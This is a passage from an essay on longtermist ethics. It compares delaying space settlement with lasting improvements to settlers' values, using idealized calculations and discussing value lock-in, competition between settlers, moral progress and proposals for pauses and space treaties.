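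With settlement, the effect has to last about 7,400 years on average (r of about 0.000135 a year) to match the health program, compared with about 83 million years without settlement. If settlement happens, increasing the mean lifetime tenfold, from 10,000 to 100,000 years, makes the effect worth 10,000 times more, because the total value up to a given date grows with the fourth power of time while settlers are filling the galaxy.

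An improvement in settlers' values can lose its effect in the same two ways as the donor's money. Later generations may abandon it, or reach a point where they would have adopted it anyway. Tarsney suspects that both happen sooner with reforms to values and institutions than with efforts to prevent extinction. People can undo a reform fairly easily, and if campaigners fail to win it now, someone else may win it later.

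### A 1% improvement with a lifetime of a million years

We can compare a fading improvement with a delay, which Tarsney didn't do, using an idealized example. Suppose the harm rate of settlement grows with the cube of time, h(t) = a · t³, and an outside event ends settlement in 10 billion years, whether or not it started late. Campaigners can either make settlement 1% less harmful, with an effect that fades with a mean lifetime L of one million years, or make it start a year late and stay a year behind until the end.

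- **All the harm of settlement:** a · T⁴/4, where T is 10¹⁰ years. This comes to 2.5 × 10³⁹ · a.
- **Harm averted by the improvement:** 0.01 · a · ∫ t³ · e^(−t/L) dt = 0.01 · a · 6L⁴ = 6 × 10²² · a. As a share of all the harm, this is 2.4 × 10⁻¹⁷.
- **Harm averted by the delay:** the last year's harm, a · T³ = 10³⁰ · a. As a share of all the harm, this is 4 × 10⁻¹⁰.

The delay averts about 17 million times as much harm as the improvement. The two would avert the same amount if 0.06 · L⁴ equaled T³, which requires a mean lifetime, L, of about 64 million years.

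A million years is a ten-thousandth of the settlement's duration. Under cubic growth, the harm done in the first million years is only the fourth power of that fraction, or one part in 10¹⁶, of the total. Even so, from about year 400 to about year 39 million, the improvement would have prevented more harm than the delay. The delay prevents more overall only because settlement continues for so long after that.

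The result depends heavily on growth continuing. The next table keeps everything else the same and changes only the shape of growth.

| Growth of the harm rate | Share averted by the fading improvement | Share averted by the delay | Mean lifetime at which they are equal |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10⁻⁶ | 10⁻¹⁰ | 100 years |
| Linear | 2 × 10⁻¹⁰ | 2 × 10⁻¹⁰ | 1 million years |
| Quadratic | 6 × 10⁻¹⁴ | 3 × 10⁻¹⁰ | 17 million years |
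| Cubic | 2.4 × 10⁻¹⁷ | 4 × 10⁻¹⁰ | 64 million years |

Real settlement would not follow a smooth cubic curve. Settlers would fill the Milky Way in a little over a million years at Tarsney's speed and then cross much emptier space. With his star densities, more of the harm comes early, and the delay's lead over a million-year improvement shrinks from 17 million times to about 15,000. The lifetime needed to match the delay stays at about 64 million years, since by then most of the settled stars are outside the galaxy. (Neither calculation allows for the expansion of space, which would slow the growth over billions of years.)

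The delay also has to last. The example lets the improvement fade but keeps the settlement a year behind schedule for 10 billion years. This is more plausible than it would be for farms, because settlers who spread at a fixed speed can't make up lost time, though they could with better ships. If a year's wait made ships just one part in 7 billion faster, settlers would reach so many more stars that the wait would increase the total harm. If the delay faded with a mean lifetime of a million years, as the improvement does, the improvement would avert 10,000 times as much harm as the delay.

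The improvement would have the same lead over the delay if the event that ended it also ended the settlement. Suppose that each year there is a one-in-a-million chance of a catastrophe that destroys everything the settlers have built. By the rule for unknown end dates, a year's delay is then as good as cutting the harm by one part in a million, while the improvement cuts it by 1%. So the delay wins in the example because the settlers survive and keep expanding after they have forgotten the improvement. If the delay postponed the settlement's end by as much as its start, it would avert no harm.

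### Whether anyone could make values last

Nobody knows how long an improvement would last. Because the harm it averts grows so steeply with its lifetime, most of the expected benefit comes from the longest plausible lifetimes. A 1% improvement with a one in 25 million chance of lasting as long as the settlement averts as much harm in expectation as the year's delay. Tarsney makes the same point about r, but he worries that much of the case for influencing the far future may depend on tiny probabilities of enormous effects, and he thinks people can reasonably hesitate to act on those. This would be less of a worry if there were a realistic way to make values permanent.

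In Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025), the philosopher William MacAskill argues that there may soon be several events with lasting effects. Values have always changed in the past, but he thinks this is weak evidence about the future, since a roulette ball also moves unpredictably until it settles into a slot. Rulers have been unable to make their values permanent because they die, can't choose the next generation's values, and leave behind institutions that drift from their aims. Advanced AI might remove each of these limits.

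His most detailed example is a constitution enforced by AGI. A government that dominated the world, or several governments bound by a treaty, could train an AI system to understand the constitution and aim to enforce it. They would give the system control over police and military machines and store copies of it in many places. If they suspected that its successors had drifted from that aim, they could reload the original and use it to check them. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman (2022) conclude in *AGI and Lock-In* that such institutions could pursue almost any chosen values for at least millions of years, and plausibly for trillions. The improvement needs to last 64 million years, which is within that range, but if it lasted only a few million years, it would be worth far less than the delay.

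Values could also become fixed without a world government. Rulers who never aged could stay in power, and parents or companies could design new minds to share their values. Settlement might also fix values. If a star system is much easier to defend than to attack, whoever settles it first can keep it indefinitely, and the first division of the stars might last as long as there are people to hold them.

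Those in power may not need a permanent mechanism from the start. A government that is secure for ten years can use that time to secure itself for the next twenty, then for forty, and so on. MacAskill calls this "lock-in escape velocity". If each period is twice as long as the one before, 23 periods last more than 64 million years. Assuming, for illustration, a 5% risk of losing power in each period, the government would have about a 31% chance of lasting through all 23. If it faced the same risk every decade instead, it would have less than a 1% chance of lasting even a thousand years.

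In *MacAskill on Value Lock-In*, a reply to an earlier statement of MacAskill's case, the economist Robin Hanson doubts that one power will suddenly take over the world. Even if that happened, he adds, the power would face competition from expanding aliens in roughly a billion years, so its values would not last forever. But an improvement doesn't have to last forever to avert more harm than a delay. In the example, an improvement that kept its full strength for a billion years and then disappeared would avert one part in a million of the harm, which is 2,500 times as much as the delay would avert.

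The more troubling objection is that the wrong values might become permanent. Persson and Savulescu (2024), in *On the prospects of longtermism*, agree that values could lock in, but doubt that concern for the distant future will be among them while people still favor themselves and those close to them. They also argue that harming others is easier than benefiting them, so people may do harm as a side effect even though they seldom want to. MacAskill shares some of this pessimism and thinks that a global dictator would be more likely than most people to be sadistic or psychopathic. So lock-in makes a lasting improvement possible without making one likely. Campaigners would have to get their values adopted before the lock-in, while competing with everyone else trying to do the same for their own values.

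### Whether the fastest settlers would care least

Settlement itself could also erode values. Buhler (2023), in *Why we may expect our successors not to care about suffering*, imagines two groups competing for the same stars. Both want to fill them with happy lives, but only one minds causing suffering. That group has to consider which of its plans might cause wars or create suffering minds, and it may drop some of those plans. The other group can start at once, so over time it gets more of the stars. The largest settlements should therefore tend to belong to people (or aliens, or machines) with little concern for suffering.

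The careful group might try to settle first and worry about suffering afterwards. Carl Shulman argues that patient settlers with almost any goal could do this, so competition would hardly favor any set of values. Buhler thinks suffering is a special case because some of it would happen during the expansion. Settlers who meet a rival can't put off thinking about how to avoid a war. Settlers also can't wait to deal with "suffering subroutines", the possibly sentient programs that Tomasik fears, if those programs are doing the work of settlement. The careful could instead join the careless and argue for caution, but Buhler expects the careless to push out anyone who slows them down.

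How much a careful group loses depends on where the groups start. Suppose two groups leave Earth at a tenth of the speed of light, and each star belongs to whoever reaches it first. If the careful group spends ten years on precautions before leaving, it will be one light year behind and will reach every star second. But if the groups start in different parts of the galaxy and one travels 1% more slowly, the border between them moves by only a quarter of a percent of the distance between their homes. So Buhler's effect could be overwhelming among groups leaving Earth but weak between distant civilizations.

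Buhler is deeply uncertain about how strong the effect is. One reason for doubt is that many precautions would not slow the ships. For example, settlers could claim a planet first and then decide not to fill it with wild animals. Another is that the argument depends on settlers racing each other. If one government controlled every departure, or if a treaty divided up the stars in advance, careless settlers would gain nothing by leaving first.

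MacAskill and Buhler partly disagree about whether there will be competition, but their arguments can both be right about different stages of settlement. Careless groups could win the race to the stars and then keep what they settled because star systems are easy to defend. In that case the values of whoever left first would last, and a reform that careful people adopted on Earth would reach few stars.

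### When waiting is itself an improvement

If the settlers' values stop changing when they leave, a delay gives people longer to improve those values first. If each year of waiting would reduce the settlement's harm by a fraction s of its total, and nothing changes after the settlers leave, then a delay of Δ years produces a lasting reduction of s · Δ. For example, if s is 0.1%, a ten-year delay reduces the harm by 1%.

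If each year of waiting puts one part in 5 billion of the galaxies out of reach, the direct effect of those ten years is to avert one part in 500 million of the harm. The improvement averts five million times as much. Any better values gained by waiting matter more than the lost galaxies unless s is smaller than one part in 5 billion a year, which is far too small for anyone to measure.

If values worsened by the same 0.1 points a year, a ten-year wait would increase the harm by 1%, and the galaxies lost by waiting would offset a five-millionth of that increase. Someone who thinks values have a 60% chance of improving at this rate and a 40% chance of worsening at it should expect a ten-year wait to reduce the harm by 0.2%. If the chances were equal, the two effects would cancel out.

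Tomasik's estimate of a 70% chance that settlement would add to suffering matters less here than it did for the direct effect of a delay, because people who expect settlement to be good also have a reason to wait if waiting will make it better.

All of this depends on the improvement lasting. If settlers would abandon their better values after a million years on average, the 1% improvement from ten years of waiting would avert only 2.4 × 10⁻¹⁷ of the harm in the cubic example. The delay's direct effect would be more than 100 million times larger. The improvement would also be worth little if settlers could easily learn from Earth after leaving, because they would then get the better values anyway. Waiting is therefore most valuable if lock-in is still to come. It was similarly valuable in New Zealand when it lasted until people had been vaccinated.

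### Whether values would improve during the wait

In the Center on Long-Term Risk's *Differential Intellectual Progress as a Positive-Sum Project* (2013), Tomasik imagines that people in the Middle Ages had developed technology so fast that they were about to build advanced AI. Their beliefs and institutions would have improved quickly too, but he doubts they would have matched what people learned over the following centuries. He therefore wants understanding of ethics, society and cooperation to advance ahead of powerful technology.

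If moral progress comes only from economic growth, and growth also brings space settlement closer, slowing growth would delay both, and people would settle space later with the same values. Tomasik says the right comparison is between how much wisdom people gain for each step of economic growth when growth is slow and when it is fast. He suspects they gain more when it is slow, since they would have longer to adapt to each new level of power. He compares this to crystals, which have fewer defects when they grow slowly.

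He takes seriously the possibility that waiting could make things worse. Conditions are fairly good now, and if people wait too long, they might have to decide during another cold war. Slower growth might also make countries less tolerant or cause wars that speed up military research. He prefers to increase wisdom directly, for example by teaching philosophy and social science alongside technical subjects or by designing international institutions for cooperation, which would raise s without requiring anyone to stop. He thinks such broad efforts are probably less effective per dollar than direct work on AI risks, but not by a huge margin.

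Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* (2025), by MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse, gives reasons to doubt that more time would bring better values. The abolition of slavery and the spread of democracy look like progress, but people who grew up with modern values would naturally think so. The trend may also have depended on events that could have gone differently, such as which country industrialized first or who won the Second World War. If liberal values spread because they helped industrial economies, the trend might not continue once machines do most of the work.

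Many of the people who gained from past reforms fought for them through strikes and protests. Chickens can't do this, and their treatment has become much worse since 1900. Digital minds might not do it either if their designers made them content to serve. Judging the past century by how people treat the animals they raise for food, one could reasonably conclude that s was negative.

More reflection could also make people disagree more. Nearly everyone now values health and wealth because these help with almost any goal. MacAskill and Moorhouse compare people today to walkers who have each gone ten meters from the same spot in slightly different directions. They are still close together, but after a hundred miles they would be far apart. AI advisers could correct factual mistakes, but people who begin with different views might still reach different conclusions about what is good.

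Waiting could still be useful, because preventing the worst suffering requires much less agreement than bringing about the best possible future, and some of what people could learn is scientific. A test that showed which programs can suffer would help settlers with very different values, as long as they had some wish to avoid causing suffering. The case for waiting is stronger when people have a particular question to answer in that time than when they only hope that everyone will become wiser.

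### Holding off the steps that nobody can undo

A proposal from 2026 would tie the length of the wait to an achievement of this kind. Peppiatt, in *The Case Against The Stars*, a book written during an internship at the Center for Reducing Suffering, argues that people should not begin irreversible settlement until someone has demonstrated reliable safeguards against suffering. The argument is that people ought not to take a step now if four conditions hold:

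1. They effectively can't reverse it.
2. It carries a risk of catastrophic harm that is reliably above zero, even if nobody can say how large the harm would be.
3. They can't reliably prevent that harm under present conditions.
4. They can postpone the step without giving up comparable benefits.

Peppiatt thinks that sending microbes to other star systems, founding colonies that can survive and act independently, and creating vast populations of animals or digital minds each meet all four conditions. A Moon base that depended on supplies from Earth would not meet them all, because people could still shut it down.

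Supporters of settlement are most likely to dispute the fourth condition. For them, losing the galaxies that a wait puts out of reach matters little. But if settlement would protect humanity from even a one-in-a-million yearly risk of extinction, they would see each year of waiting as a loss about 5,000 times as large as the loss of those galaxies. Peppiatt could partly answer them by citing Tarsney, who notes that spreading out clearly protects people from asteroids and supervolcanoes, but that these are probably minor dangers compared with engineered diseases or AI, against which it may offer little protection.

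Waiting may also have irreversible consequences. A government might lock in cruel values on Earth before the safeguards were ready, or someone else might leave Earth first. If nobody ever demonstrated the safeguards, the pause would become a permanent ban. Peppiatt's rule would permit this because its conditions contain no deadline. Supporters of settlement would therefore have good reason to ask beforehand what evidence would end the wait.

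### Who would gain by breaking a pause

A country that kept its own citizens on Earth would achieve little if another country launched ships. Tomasik warns that if only the thoughtful slow down, the careless would win, and the result could be worse than if nobody had slowed down. He considers the United States slowing its technology while China does not, and guesses that the slower overall pace would matter more than which country was ahead, since China could become as humane within a few decades. That reasoning is weaker for settlement, because if the first ships to leave can keep what they reach, catching up a few decades later would be too late.

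The effect of broken pauses can be large. Suppose that ten countries or companies are able to send self-copying probes to other stars, and that each has a 1% chance per year of breaking a pause. The pause then has only a 37% chance of lasting ten years. Suppose also that if it lasts, settlement becomes 1% less harmful, but if someone breaks it, settlement ends up 5% more harmful than it would have been without a pause, because whoever breaks it is likely to care less about suffering than the rest. The pause is then worth attempting only if the chance that someone breaks it is below about 17%. (These figures are invented.)

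*Space governance*, a guide by the career advice organization 80,000 Hours, says that delaying risky moves in space "probably isn't the only strategy". A serious delay might need more international agreement than anyone can achieve. Companies have a financial reason to go ahead. The private space industry is worth just over $300 billion, and launch costs have fallen from about $50,000 per kilogram on the Space Shuttle to less than $1,500. Governments want reconnaissance satellites and fear that a rival will dominate space. Few of these companies and governments are trying to reach other stars, but they are building the industry that would make it possible.

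The organization instead proposes agreeing early on how to divide property in space, settle disputes and restrict weapons. It suggests that agreement about the distant future could even be easier to reach than agreement about asteroid mining, because a government that cares little about gains in a thousand years gives up little by promising to share them, and the promise makes it look cooperative. One of the organization's reasons for hope is that the United States Constitution has survived while the country's population grew more than a hundredfold.

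The record of space law is less encouraging. Most of the general rules come from the Outer Space Treaty of 1967. A stricter agreement about the Moon's resources followed in 1979, but the biggest space powers didn't join it. The United States, Luxembourg and the United Arab Emirates have since passed their own laws on property or mining in space. More than 40 countries have signed the Artemis Accords, an American-led framework for space exploration, while China and Russia have announced a rival arrangement for the Moon.

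Dividing up the stars by treaty in advance would still address Buhler's problem better than a pause alone. A group with a guaranteed share could spend ten years on precautions without losing that share to a faster rival. The treaty could also require safeguards before departure, which would improve settlement without necessarily delaying it. Countries that expect to be behind would gain the most and the leading country the least, so the best time to sign is probably before anyone knows who will lead.

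A country would give up much more by keeping the promise once it was able to launch. MacAskill suggests that countries could enforce treaties by building police and military AI systems that obey the treaties, provided that each side could inspect the other's systems and verify their goals. These systems might make a pause last, but they would also create a way to lock in values on Earth, and a group that gained control of them could decide which values the settlers took with them.
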